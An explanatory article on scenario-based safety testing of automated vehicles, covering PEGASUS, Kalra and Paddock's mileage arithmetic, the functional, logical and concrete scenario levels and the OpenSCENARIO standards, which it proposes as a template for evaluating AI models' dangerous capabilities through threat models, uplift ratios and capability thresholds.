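# Functional, logical and concrete scenarios in automated-driving tests as a template for AI misuse evaluation

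## Why automated vehicles are tested by scenario

Scenario-based testing is a way to judge whether an automated vehicle is safe enough to release. Engineers describe traffic situations that could end in a crash, reproduce them in simulation, on a proving ground or on the road, and measure what the vehicle does. The German research project PEGASUS developed a version of the method for motorway driving between 2016 and 2019. In this version, engineers first describe each situation in words, then set ranges for its measurable values, and finally choose exact values to test. People who evaluate AI models for misuse similarly have to turn a worry expressed in words, for example that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, into specific tasks and prompts for the model.

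The vehicles in question are mostly Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) explains in its project summary, *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods*, that at this level the system controls the vehicle and drivers may do something else without monitoring it, but they must be able to take over whenever the system prompts them. Mercedes-Benz received German approval for such a system in 2021, for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Since a Level 3 driver may be reading, the maker can't rely on the driver to correct a mistake as it happens, as a watching driver can at lower levels. The maker therefore needs evidence before release that the software will cope alone at least until the handover is complete.

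### What driving alone can prove

Test driving is a difficult way to measure the safety of automated vehicles, because even human drivers have few accidents per mile. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it does no worse than human drivers.

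Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, so that the chance of a mile without a death is R = 1 − F. If each mile is an independent trial, the chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. A fleet that has driven n miles without a death can claim, with confidence C, that its death rate is no higher than F once Rⁿ has fallen to 1 − C. For 95% confidence, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark must have only a 5% chance of so clean a record. Solving for n gives

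n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −2.996, and the denominator is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, which gives roughly 275 million miles. At this confidence level, dividing three by the failure rate gives about the same result. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

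That is the favourable case, in which nobody dies during the test. If one person does, the version of the formula that allows for failures gives a distance of about 435 million miles. Either result would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the rate with some precision or to show a real improvement, and did the same for injuries and for crashes of all kinds. The times in brackets are for the same fleet of a hundred cars.

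| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
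| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The second row has a grim side. To know the death rate to within 20%, the analyst has to observe about 96 deaths.

These figures are for fully autonomous cars that drive wherever people do, and the benchmark is the rate for all US traffic. A Level 3 motorway system would need a benchmark for motorways. The method would be the same, but the safer human drivers are on those roads, the longer the test has to be.

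Other calculations give different distances but lead to the same conclusion. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) puts the distance needed to show that a car is as safe as a human driver at 30 million miles. This is lower than the RAND figure for two reasons. The paper assumes one fatal accident per million hours at 30 miles per hour, about three times the RAND death rate, and it calculates only the distance over which one such accident would be expected, whereas 95% confidence would require three times that distance. For a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, its figure rises to 30 billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworked the RAND problem using Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst begins with an assumption about the failure rate and updates it as the miles accumulate. It tried several starting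 assumptions and still arrived at prohibitive distances.

Developers also keep changing the software, and *Certified Control* (2021) points out that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles driven before it. Even if developers waited 12.5 years for a fleet to build its record, that record would be for a version of the software no longer in use.

Distance evidence has nevertheless improved greatly since 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that fleet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but Waymo says it still has too few miles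 for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, roughly as one would expect from the RAND arithmetic. The record also pools many software releases, and it accumulated after the cars were on the road. To decide whether to release a new version, the company relies on other evidence, which it assembles in a safety case, a structured argument that the system carries no unreasonable risk.

Comparing crash rates takes some care even for the more common kinds of crash. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to remove hundreds of redundant records from the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 before they could compare rates. Companies are also more likely than private drivers to report every minor crash that qualifies.

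Mileage therefore works well for measuring frequent events after release, but poorly for ruling out rare ones beforehand. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside road driving. They listed simulation and scenario testing among the options, but did not promise that these would be enough.

### Scenes, scenarios and exposure

Most test miles are uneventful, so scenario-based tests cover only the situations that might matter. Testers need a vocabulary to describe those situations.

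A scene is a snapshot of one instant, including each vehicle's position and speed, the road and the weather. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actors, their surroundings and their actions. For example, a van pulling into the gap ahead of a car and then braking is a scenario, and the instant its wheels cross the lane marking is one scene within it. The system under test may be the driving software alone, running in a simulator, or the complete vehicle on a track. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as road types, speeds and weather. The domain limits what must be tested, because a system that operates only on motorways need not be tested at a village crossroads.

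Exposure is how often a situation occurs in real use. A long test drive on typical routes accounts for it automatically, since the car meets each situation about as often as its future owners will. Scenario-based testing saves millions of miles of driving, but engineers must then estimate exposure separately. If a car fails in 3 of 100 staged cut-ins by a van, they can't calculate an accident rate without also knowing how often vans cut in on real roads, and how often they do so as sharply as in the tests.

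### PEGASUS

PEGASUS ran from 1 January 2016 to 30 June 2019. Its 17 German partners included the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and TU Darmstadt. The project cost about €34.5 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy paid €16.3 million. The partners said that the basic technology for automated driving already existed, but that existing methods for testing and releasing it were insufficient, too expensive and too complex. They wanted criteria, tools and scenarios that the whole industry would accept. They organised the work around two questions: what level of performance people should expect of an automated vehicle, and how to verify that it consistently reaches that level.

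The worked example is a Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives on motorways and similar roads with lane markings at 0 to 130 km/h. It follows other traffic through stop-and-go jams, changes lanes by itself, brakes in an emergency and avoids collisions.

The PEGASUS method starts from this use case. Its users derive requirements from laws, standards and guidelines, and use these to set the criteria for passing a test. In parallel, they collect recordings from test drives, field studies, driving simulators and accidents, convert them to a common format, and sort them into scenarios with ranges of values, which they store in a shared database. They then add pass criteria to each scenario and derive individual test cases from it. After running the tests, they evaluate and classify the results, assess the remaining risk, and use the outcome as evidence in the safety argument for release.

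The plan combines simulation, proving-ground tests and drives in real traffic. Simulation covers all the scenarios in the database, and software automatically varies the values to find dangerous combinations. Testers run a selection of the scenarios on the proving ground, partly to check that the simulation was right. Drives in real traffic follow prescribed routes, times and weather, but they have no direct link to the scenario database. The plan adds any unforeseen events from these drives, which the slides call "surprises", to the database.

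In *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its part of the project, Speh, Brade and colleagues list among the central questions how to ensure that the test cases are complete and where the PEGASUS approach itself has gaps. Two successor projects, described by Galbas (2020) in *V&V Methods*, extended the approach from motorways to city streets and to Levels 4 and 5. VV-Methods (VVM) worked on methods for technical assurance, and SET Level 4to5 worked on simulation.

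### Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as finding unknown flaws in a power station's software. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should start with the decision the evaluation is meant to inform, such as whether a developer should deploy a model or a policymaker should control access to it more strictly. Evaluators should then define a threat model, which describes who might use the system to cause harm, by what steps and against what target. In one of the paper's examples, developers without a security background use an AI model to build automated attack tools. A risk scenario is an instance of a threat model with the actor, target and time frame filled in. Evaluators should specify this scenario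 before they derive the capabilities to test and write tasks for them.

A model's ability alone does not show how much danger it adds, because a would-be attacker also has search engines and textbooks. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with the AI system than with other available sources of help. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people using only conventional tools. A value of 1 means the model added nothing, and a value of 5 means it made people five times as effective. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given someone a new capability. Measuring U requires a controlled experiment with human participants, and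 Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third arm in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything.

The results inform decisions about release and safeguards through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must act. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), threat modelling identifies the thresholds and dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model has reached them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons largely share the same elements: the user is not an expert, the model's help is enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the uplift is material. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)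 quotes one company's threshold, which counts help only if it goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

Like vehicle engineers, evaluators cannot measure the final harm directly. Fatal crashes are too rare to wait for. No one may stage a biological attack, so researchers have to use safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. In both fields, the release decision rests on a limited set of tests. After release, the highway chauffeur will meet combinations of speed, distance and rain that engineers never tried, and the model will receive requests that evaluators never wrote. Engineers and evaluators therefore have to explain how their test results can support a claim about situations that nobody has tested.

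## Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that developers describe each scenario at three levels of detail, which they called functional, logical and concrete.

### Why one description is not enough

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, divides development into phases. Menzel and colleagues examined what each phase needs from a scenario. At the start, experts discuss in ordinary language what could go wrong and rate each hazardous situation by how often it arises, how badly it could end and whether the people involved could still control it. Engineers then write measurable technical requirements, so "keep a safe distance" has to become a distance in metres. At the end, tests in a simulator or on a test track need exact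 values to be repeatable.

| Phase | Requirements for the description of a scenario |
|---|---|
| Concept | C1: experts can write it in natural language, using the terms of their field. C2: it has a semi-formal structure, so that experts mean the same thing by the same term. |
| System development | S1: it contains ranges for the values that describe the situation. S2: it has a formal notation that software can process. |
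| Testing | T1: it gives exact values, so that testers can run and repeat it. T2: it contains no inconsistencies. T3: machines can read it efficiently. |

No single description can meet all seven requirements. Natural language (C1) conflicts with formal notation (S2) and with an efficient machine-readable format (T3), because software struggles with ordinary sentences and people can't read compact data files. Ranges (S1) conflict with exact values (T1), because a test rig needs a specific value and a range doesn't provide one. (The paper's text has T2 here, apparently by mistake, since T2 in its list concerns inconsistencies.) Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed three linked descriptions, each derived from the previous one as development proceeds.

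### The three levels

A functional scenario describes in words the things involved and how they relate. The description must be consistent and use an agreed vocabulary that suits the system. The vocabulary for a motorway pilot must cover road geometry and weather, while the vocabulary for a parking-garage pilot must cover the building's layout and may not need to include weather. ISO's later definition, which FAME's *Functional scenario* (2025) reproduces in an EU-funded glossary, adds that such a description generally contains no specific physical values. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway.

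A logical scenario describes the same things and relations in a formal notation, using parameters with ranges. Engineers may also assign a probability distribution to any range or link ranges through correlations or numerical conditions.

A concrete scenario gives every parameter one fixed value.

Functional and logical scenarios each cover many possible situations, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out, while a concrete scenario is one particular case. A logical scenario restates the functional scenario's words as quantities with units. A concrete scenario can keep the same notation and only fixes a value for each quantity.

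*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers and industry widely adopted the three levels, and *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still uses them as its taxonomy. Researchers have since added the abstract scenario, a machine-readable level between functional and logical.

### A vocabulary in six layers

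Menzel and colleagues suggested taking the vocabulary from existing documents, such as traffic regulations and the German guidelines for building motorways. PEGASUS researchers sorted these terms with a layer model. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's history. Fabian Schuldt and colleagues started with four layers. The PEGASUS work separated the road from its signs and markings, which made five, and added a sixth layer for digital information. Scholtes and colleagues extended the model to city streets and redrew some of the boundaries, because earlier versions had moved objects from layer to layer. The table applies their version to the truck example.

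| Layer | Contents | Terms in the truck example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Course of the road, lanes, markings, permanent signs | Two-lane motorway, right lane, curve |
| 2. Roadside structures | Guard rails, buildings, trees, bridges | None |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadworks, debris, markings hidden under soil | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians and animals, with their movements | Car, truck, "follows" |
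| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy road | None |
| 6. Digital information | Messages between vehicles, states of traffic lights and switchable signs | None |

The layers also work as a checklist. Four of them are empty in the example, so someone has to specify details such as whether it is raining before anyone can run it.

Layers 1 to 3 contain whatever stays the same throughout the scenario, and anything that changes belongs to layer 4 or above. A tree beside the road therefore belongs to layer 2 while it stands, to layer 4 while it is falling, and to layer 3 if it lies across the lane for the whole scenario. A traffic light belongs to two layers, because its post is part of layer 1 and its changing colour is part of layer 6.

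Scholtes and colleagues include only what is physically observable and does not depend on any one road user. They therefore exclude goals, values and norms. They also exclude the friction coefficient, because it depends on the tyre as well as the road. Engineers can calculate it afterwards from the road surface, the weather and the tyre.

### From a truck in a curve to a set of numbers

To turn a functional scenario into a logical one, engineers have to assign parameters to every term. In the truck example, Menzel and colleagues describe the lanes by a width, the curve by a radius and each vehicle by its position along the lane. "Follows" becomes an inequality requiring the truck to be further along the lane than the car. The parameters and the inequality below are theirs, but all the numbers are illustrative. Positions refer to the middle of each vehicle.

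| Term | Parameter or condition | Range (illustrative) | Concrete value (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Width | 3.5 to 3.9 m | 3.75 m |
| Curve | Radius | 1,000 to 5,000 m | 2,000 m |
| Car | Position *c* | 0 to 100 m | 40 m |
| Truck | Position *t* | 30 to 180 m | 90 m |
| Follows | *t* > *c* | – | 90 > 40, so it holds |

Without the inequality, the ranges would allow situations that contradict the verbal description. If testers drew both positions independently, with every value in a range equally likely, the possible pairs would form a rectangle of 100 by 150, with an area of 15,000. The pairs that put the truck behind the car form a right triangle with two sides of 70 and an area of 70²/2 = 2,450. The truck would therefore follow the car in about 16% of the draws.

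Menzel and colleagues deliberately kept the list of parameters short. They note that a truck also has dimensions, weight and engine power, and a simulation of this scene could not run without a speed for each vehicle.

A range shows which values are possible, and a distribution shows how often they occur. In the paper's example, every range has a distribution that describes the parameter in real traffic. If most lanes are close to 3.75 m wide, testers who sample from a bell-shaped distribution will draw widths near 3.75 m far more often than widths near 3.5 m, while those who use a uniform distribution will draw all widths equally often. Probabilities apply only to intervals within a range. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), or ISO 34505, notes that one exact combination of continuous values has a probability of zero. Engineers can estimate the exposure for curves with a radius between 1,900 and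 2,100 m, but not for a radius of exactly 2,000 m.

Correlations are looser constraints than inequalities. For example, lane width correlates with curve radius, so testers who sampled the two independently would get too many combinations that are rare on real roads. Neurohr and colleagues report that practitioners did not adopt relations between parameter ranges, and that OpenSCENARIO, the industry's standard format for scenarios, therefore left them out of its version for logical scenarios.

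The truck example also covers little more than a single scene. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018), a set of slides from PEGASUS research at DLR, gives ranges for successive moments of a cut-in. A car approaches from behind in the left lane, between 1 and 45 m/s faster than the car under test. Between 2 and 20 seconds later it begins to cross the lane marking, now travelling between 5 m/s slower and 2 m/s faster than the tested car. After another 0.5 to 4 seconds it is halfway across.

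### What a concrete scenario leaves open

Even when every parameter has a value, nobody knows yet how the scenario will end. Neurohr and colleagues point out that the 2018 definition leaves unclear whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. They resolve this by separating the description before a run from the record after it. The record is a function that assigns a scene to every moment. In their example, an object starts at the point (−50, 100) and moves at the constant velocity (10, −5) for 20 seconds, so its position at time *t* is

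(−50 + 10*t*, 100 − 5*t*).

The truck could follow a formula like this, but the car under test can't, because the engineers want to find out how it behaves. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) therefore treats the outcome of a concrete scenario as hypothetical. *Terms and definitions*, the glossary of ASAM, the association that publishes OpenSCENARIO, is stricter. It defines a concrete scenario as having a fixed value for everything at every point in time, which fits a record of a completed run better than a test plan.

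The tested car chooses its own actions, so it can depart from the scenario even when the testers set every starting value correctly. In a scenario where it should follow a truck, for example, it might change lanes after five seconds and overtake. Hungar proposes writing a separate logical scenario for each distinct action of the tested car, one for braking and one for changing lanes, and stopping the run if the car does the other.

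### From concrete scenario to test case

A test case is a concrete scenario together with the behaviour expected of the system and a pass or fail criterion. Menzel and colleagues add that testers must specify the equipment. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer argue in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) for keeping the criteria out of the scenario itself.

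Their worked example is an adaptive cruise control, which here only has to hold the speed the driver sets. The car is alone on a two-lane motorway with a curve. The logical scenario allows lanes between 2.5 and 3.9 m wide, a curvature of up to 0.001 per metre (a radius of at least 1,000 m), an initial speed of 80 to 160 km/h and a set speed of 60 to 200 km/h. In the concrete scenario, the lanes are 3.75 m wide and the curvature is 0.0005 per metre (a radius of 2,000 m). The car starts at 150 km/h, and two seconds later the driver sets the cruise control to 120 km/h.

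Steimle and colleagues then add two criteria. Once the car has first reached 120 km/h, it must stay between 114 and 120 km/h. While the system is active, its average deceleration over any two seconds must not exceed 3.5 m/s². Slowing from 150 to 120 km/h, a drop of 8.3 m/s, takes about 2.4 seconds of steady braking at that limit.

As written, these criteria would pass a cruise control that did not respond to the driver and stayed at 150 km/h. The speed criterion applies only after the car has reached 120 km/h, and the braking criterion limits deceleration without requiring any. Steimle and colleagues deliberately kept the example simple. If they added a deadline for reaching the set speed, the same drive would fail, even though the concrete scenario would be identical.

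Sources differ on how to separate a scenario from a test case. The vocabulary standard ISO 34501, *Road vehicles* (2022), allows a "test scenario" to contain success criteria, and ISO 34505 allows the criteria to be either included or kept separate. Steimle and colleagues recommend avoiding the term "test scenario" because it doesn't show whether the criteria are included.

### Hard cases for the definitions

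A logical scenario can fix some parameters at a single value. In Hungar's cut-in, the tested car and the vehicle ahead of it both start at exactly 22 m/s (about 79 km/h), while the other parameters have ranges. The 2018 definition of a logical scenario mentions only ranges, but the ISO definition in FAME's *Logical scenario* (2025) allows fixed values because it requires ranges for only some of the parameters. If every parameter had a single value, the parameter space would be a single point, and the scenario would be a concrete one written in logical notation. Fixing a value also limits the conclusions the tests can support. The motorway pilot in Hungar's slides may drive at up to 130 km/h, but these tests cover only a starting speed of 79 km/h.

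Everyone at a hazard meeting will understand the sentence "an aggressive driver cuts in", but the six-layer model doesn't include a driver's temperament. One engineer might translate "aggressive" as a gap of less than 10 m, and another as an abrupt lane change into a larger gap. These versions test different abilities, so a car might pass one and fail the other. Under the rules of Menzel and colleagues, the word is not ready for use until the vocabulary assigns parameters to it.

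Such a translation is possible where the system has a natural scale. In the cruise-control example, Steimle and colleagues express the driver's need for safety as the small, medium or large distance that the driver wants to keep from the vehicle ahead.

One way to check a translation is to reverse it. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (2023) describes how to recover the relations of a functional scenario from a concrete one by testing whether the values meet the condition that defines each word. A program can test "follows" by comparing two positions, but it can't test "aggressive" until somebody sets a threshold.

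A combination of values can be physically impossible even when each value lies within its range. In the truck example, a car at 49 m and a truck at 50 m satisfy the inequality. But if the truck is 16.5 m long and the car 4.5 m, their midpoints must be at least 10.5 m apart or the vehicles overlap.

A less obvious case occurs in Hungar's cut-in scenario, where the approaching car's speed may fall by up to 40 m/s in the 2 to 20 seconds before it crosses the marking. If the car loses all 40 m/s in 2 seconds, it decelerates at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car can achieve. The slide abridges the list of parameters, so the full version may contain a condition that rules this out.

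Functional scenarios must be consistent by definition, and requirement T2 bans inconsistencies from tests. At the logical level, however, the conditions that exclude impossible combinations of parameter values are optional. If engineers leave them out, a program that picks values automatically will eventually pick an impossible combination.

Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019), in *From Functional to Logical Scenarios*, build such conditions into a program that converts scenarios automatically. Some conditions link different objects. A vehicle that approaches another must be the faster of the two, and successive stretches of a lane must have the same width where they meet. Other conditions link the parameters of one object, such as the length of a hilltop, which follows from its radius and the slopes on either side. The program saves these conditions in a separate file for whoever chooses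 the values later.

Conditions can also exclude relevant scenarios, and the 2019 paper warns that engineers must select them carefully. For instance, a condition based on the motorway construction guidelines would exclude any stretch of road that does not comply with them, but an automated car may still have to drive there.

### What each step adds and loses

Turning words into parameters makes a scenario measurable, but someone has to judge which quantities represent each word and where their ranges end. The 2019 paper automates this step because it takes a great deal of manual work and different people may interpret the same description differently. The program organizes keywords such as "car" and "follow" by layer, using the older five-layer version of the model, and gives each keyword the parameters that the simulator's file formats require. This makes the translation uniform, but a word's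 meaning then depends on the file format, and any aspect for which the format has no field is lost.

The researchers generated more than 10,000 functional scenarios and selected 30 to check nine aspects of the program. All 30 ran in simulation as described. The researchers do not call this a formal evaluation, because they had no agreed metric or common set of scenarios. The result shows that the files work and that the vehicles carry out the described manoeuvres, but it can't show that the program's rules for "follow" cover the ways in which people follow trucks on real motorways. Those rules still depend on human judgement, and they are written into the program's source code. The researchers list this as a limitation and would prefer an explicit model that others can trace.

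Language models have since made the step easier. *PlannerForge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses a plain-language request to fill in a fixed list of settings, while conventional software handles the road map and the vehicles' movements. This weakens one premise of the 2018 argument, that machines have difficulty with natural language, but ranges and exact values still conflict. The judgement has moved again, this time into the defaults, because the system inserts a preset value when the model omits a setting or gives an invalid one. The validity check can reject a traffic density that is not on the permitted list, but it can't detect that "light" was the wrong choice for a user who meant rush hour.

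Mistakes at this step affect everything that follows. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* applies the same distinction to the whole operational design domain, which engineers also describe first in words and then in parameters. It identifies mismatches between the two descriptions as a major source of gaps in specifications. Hungar compares logical scenarios to computer programs and concludes that they need testing themselves, since no program of reasonable complexity is correct at the first attempt.

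Choosing exact values makes a scenario executable and repeatable but leaves the rest of the range untested. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, and testers can run only some of them. According to the ISO definition in FAME's *Concrete scenario* (2025), the values may be defaults, random picks or based on engineering judgement, so meeting the definition does not guarantee that they represent the rest of the range. If the car keeps its distance from the truck in a curve with a radius of 2,000 m, the testers still have to run another test for a radius of 1,000 m or justify applying the first result to the tighter curve.

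## Abstract scenarios and the OpenSCENARIO standard

A logical scenario suits situations in which engineers can list every quantity that may vary. The list becomes unmanageable when several vehicles interact, because the order of events varies as well as the speeds and distances. Neurohr and colleagues use the example of a slow tractor on a country road with one lane in each direction. Three cars drive behind it, two cars approach from the other direction, and by the end all three have overtaken the tractor. They can overtake it in 3! = 6 orders, and since they may also pass one another, they can end up in any of 6 orders in front of it. There are 10 ways to divide the two oncoming cars among the three drivers who might wait for them, if some oncoming cars may also go by without making anyone wait. That gives 6 × 6 × 10 = 360 sequences of manoeuvres before anyone has chosen a speed. For *n*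 cars behind the tractor and *m* oncoming cars, the number is

(*n*!)² × (*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!).

With five of each, it exceeds 3.6 million.

To write this as a logical scenario, an engineer would need parameters for all these choices and driver models able to carry out every combination. It is easier to require only that the three cars start behind the tractor and end in front of it, whatever they do in between. This is an abstract scenario, a machine-readable statement of the constraints that a set of scenarios must meet. It belongs between the functional and the logical level, because software can process it but nobody has to spell out the parameters or their values.

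Researchers had worked on such constraint languages since 2011, at first to prove that manoeuvres on multi-lane motorways were safe. Interest grew when developers turned to city traffic. Neurohr and colleagues published the first definition of an abstract scenario in 2021, and ASAM adopted it a year later.

### OpenSCENARIO XML

ASAM publishes two standards under the name OpenSCENARIO. The older one, OpenSCENARIO XML, is a file format that the simulation company VIRES promoted during PEGASUS. ASAM took it over and released version 1.0.0 in March 2020. The current version, 1.4.0, dates from May 2026 (ASAM, 2026). A file is organised like a storyboard, in which each event consists of a trigger and an action. For example, a car changes lanes once it comes within a set distance of the vehicle ahead. According to ASAM's *Introduction*, the format excludes driver models and test verdicts, so testers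 have to supply both.

The format began with concrete scenarios. In ASAM's *Cut-in* example, the car under test drives at 100 km/h in the right lane of a motorway, 84 m behind another vehicle at the same speed. A third vehicle starts 100 m further back in the left lane, at 110 km/h. Once it is 20 m ahead of the car under test, it moves into the right lane along a prescribed path.

OpenSCENARIO 1.1, released in 2021, added logical scenarios. ASAM (2022) explained that an XML scenario file is always concrete on its own, because every parameter must have a default value. To make it logical, engineers attach a second file that replaces the defaults. According to ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file*, this file can contain lists of values, ranges with a step width, or probability distributions. If the second car's speed runs from 100 to 120 km/h in steps of 5 and its starting distance from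 60 to 120 m in steps of 20, the simulator generates 5 × 4 = 20 concrete scenarios. To make parameters depend on each other, engineers can list the permitted combinations. The simulator sets all these values when it loads the file, before the scenario starts.

### OpenSCENARIO DSL

The second standard is a programming language (DSL stands for "domain-specific language"). ASAM released it as OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0 in July 2022 and planned to merge it with the XML format by the end of 2024. Instead, it split the two into separately numbered standards to prevent confusion, according to ASAM's *Backward compatibility* chapter. ASAM encourages the project groups to keep the two standards aligned, but no longer requires it. Version 2.1.0 of the DSL standard was released in March 2024, and the current version, 2.2.0, on 19 March 2026 (ASAM, 2026).

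An XML file specifies what the simulator should do and when. In the DSL, engineers can instead state constraints and let software find scenarios that meet them, or they can write logical and concrete scenarios. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, estimate that a scenario takes about 20 to 50 lines in the DSL and 150 to 300 in XML, although far more tools support XML.

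Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, give a short example in which car v1 overtakes car v2.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `scenario traffic.overtake:` | The scenario's name |
| `v1: car` and `v2: car` | There are two cars, of any make or colour. |
| `do parallel():` | The two branches below run side by side. |
| `v2.drive()` | First branch: v2 drives, with no further conditions. |
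| `serial:` | Second branch: v1 completes phases A, B and C in that order. |
| `A: v1.drive() with:` | Phase A begins. Its conditions follow. |
| `lane(same_as: v2, at: start)` | At the start, v1 is in the same lane as v2. |
| `lane(left_of: v2, at: end)` | When phase A ends, v1 is to the left of v2. |
| `position([10..20]m, behind: v2, at: start)` | At the start, v1 is 10 to 20 m behind. |
| `B: v1.drive() with:` | Phase B begins. |
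| `position([1..10]m, ahead_of: v2, at: end)` | When phase B ends, v1 is 1 to 10 m ahead. |
| `C: v1.drive() with:` | Phase C begins. |
| `lane(same_as: v2, at: end)` | When phase C ends, v1 is back in v2's lane. |
| `position([5..10]m, ahead_of: v2, at: end)` | It is then 5 to 10 m ahead. |

The code contains no speeds, map or durations. ASAM's *Semantics* chapter defines the code's meaning through the recordings, or traces, that satisfy it. A trace of v1 satisfies the `serial` block only if it can be split at two moments into three stretches that meet the conditions of A, B and C, in that order.

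The constraints allow everything they don't forbid, so they can admit drives the author never intended. Suppose v2 is in the middle lane of three. Car v1 could move left to complete phase A, cross behind v2 to the right lane, pass it there and pull in ahead. This meets every condition in the table, even though v1 overtakes on the wrong side for a country that drives on the right. To exclude this drive, the author would have to require v1 to stay left of v2 throughout phase B.

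ASAM's *Scenario examples* include an unfinished draft of a United Nations lane-keeping test, and the draft has a similar gap. The test calls for a lead vehicle that swerves within its lane, but the draft constrains only the vehicle's lane and distance, so a lead vehicle that drove straight would satisfy the draft.

### How software finds a scenario

Bartocci and colleagues wrote RoadLogic, a program that turns such code into simulations. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps. A solver then searches for a sequence of moves that satisfies the code and general rules, such as a ban on collisions. A motion planner turns this plan into paths that a vehicle can drive, and a simulator runs them. A monitor then checks the recording against the original constraints. If the recording violates them, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

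The researchers generated ten simulations for each of seven scenarios, and all 70 recordings satisfied the constraints. But simulations of the same scenario were very similar, because the solver typically made a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. When the researchers supplied random starting values, the simulations varied much more, but some violated the constraints and other attempts ran out of time. The monitor can confirm that each recording belongs to the scenario, but not that the recordings represent it well.

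ASAM lets toolmakers choose whether a tool turns an abstract scenario into a single valid run, a representative selection, or whichever runs reach a coverage goal fastest. Two companies can therefore run quite different tests of the same abstract scenario, even if both their tools follow the standard. A reader of the test report needs the individual runs as well as the abstract scenario to know what a car has passed.

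### Refinement as a subset

ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* chapter defines refinement in terms of sets. Each formal scenario permits a certain set of courses of events, which ASAM calls its legal space. Scenario A is a refinement, or concretization, of scenario B if B permits everything that A permits:

permitted(A) ⊆ permitted(B).

A cut-in by a police car refines a cut-in by an emergency vehicle, which could also be an ambulance or a fire engine. Both scenarios are abstract, so refinement can happen within a level as well as between levels. Adding a constraint always produces a refinement, because it can only remove possibilities. In ASAM's tutorial, a car leaves its lane, revealing a stopped vehicle to the car behind. If the tests so far include too few lane changes to the right, the tester adds the line `keep(side == right)` and leaves the original code unchanged.

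If A refines B, the scenarios A permits are a subset of those B permits, so a car that is safe in all of B's scenarios is also safe in all of A's. Testers usually need to infer safety across all of B from tests of a few refinements, which the subset relation does not justify.

Under this definition, a scenario that contradicts itself also counts as a refinement of every other scenario. For example, code that requires a car to drive both faster and slower than 50 km/h permits nothing, and the empty set is a subset of every set. ASAM calls such code inconsistent. Engineers who add constraints step by step therefore have to check that the constraints still leave something to test.

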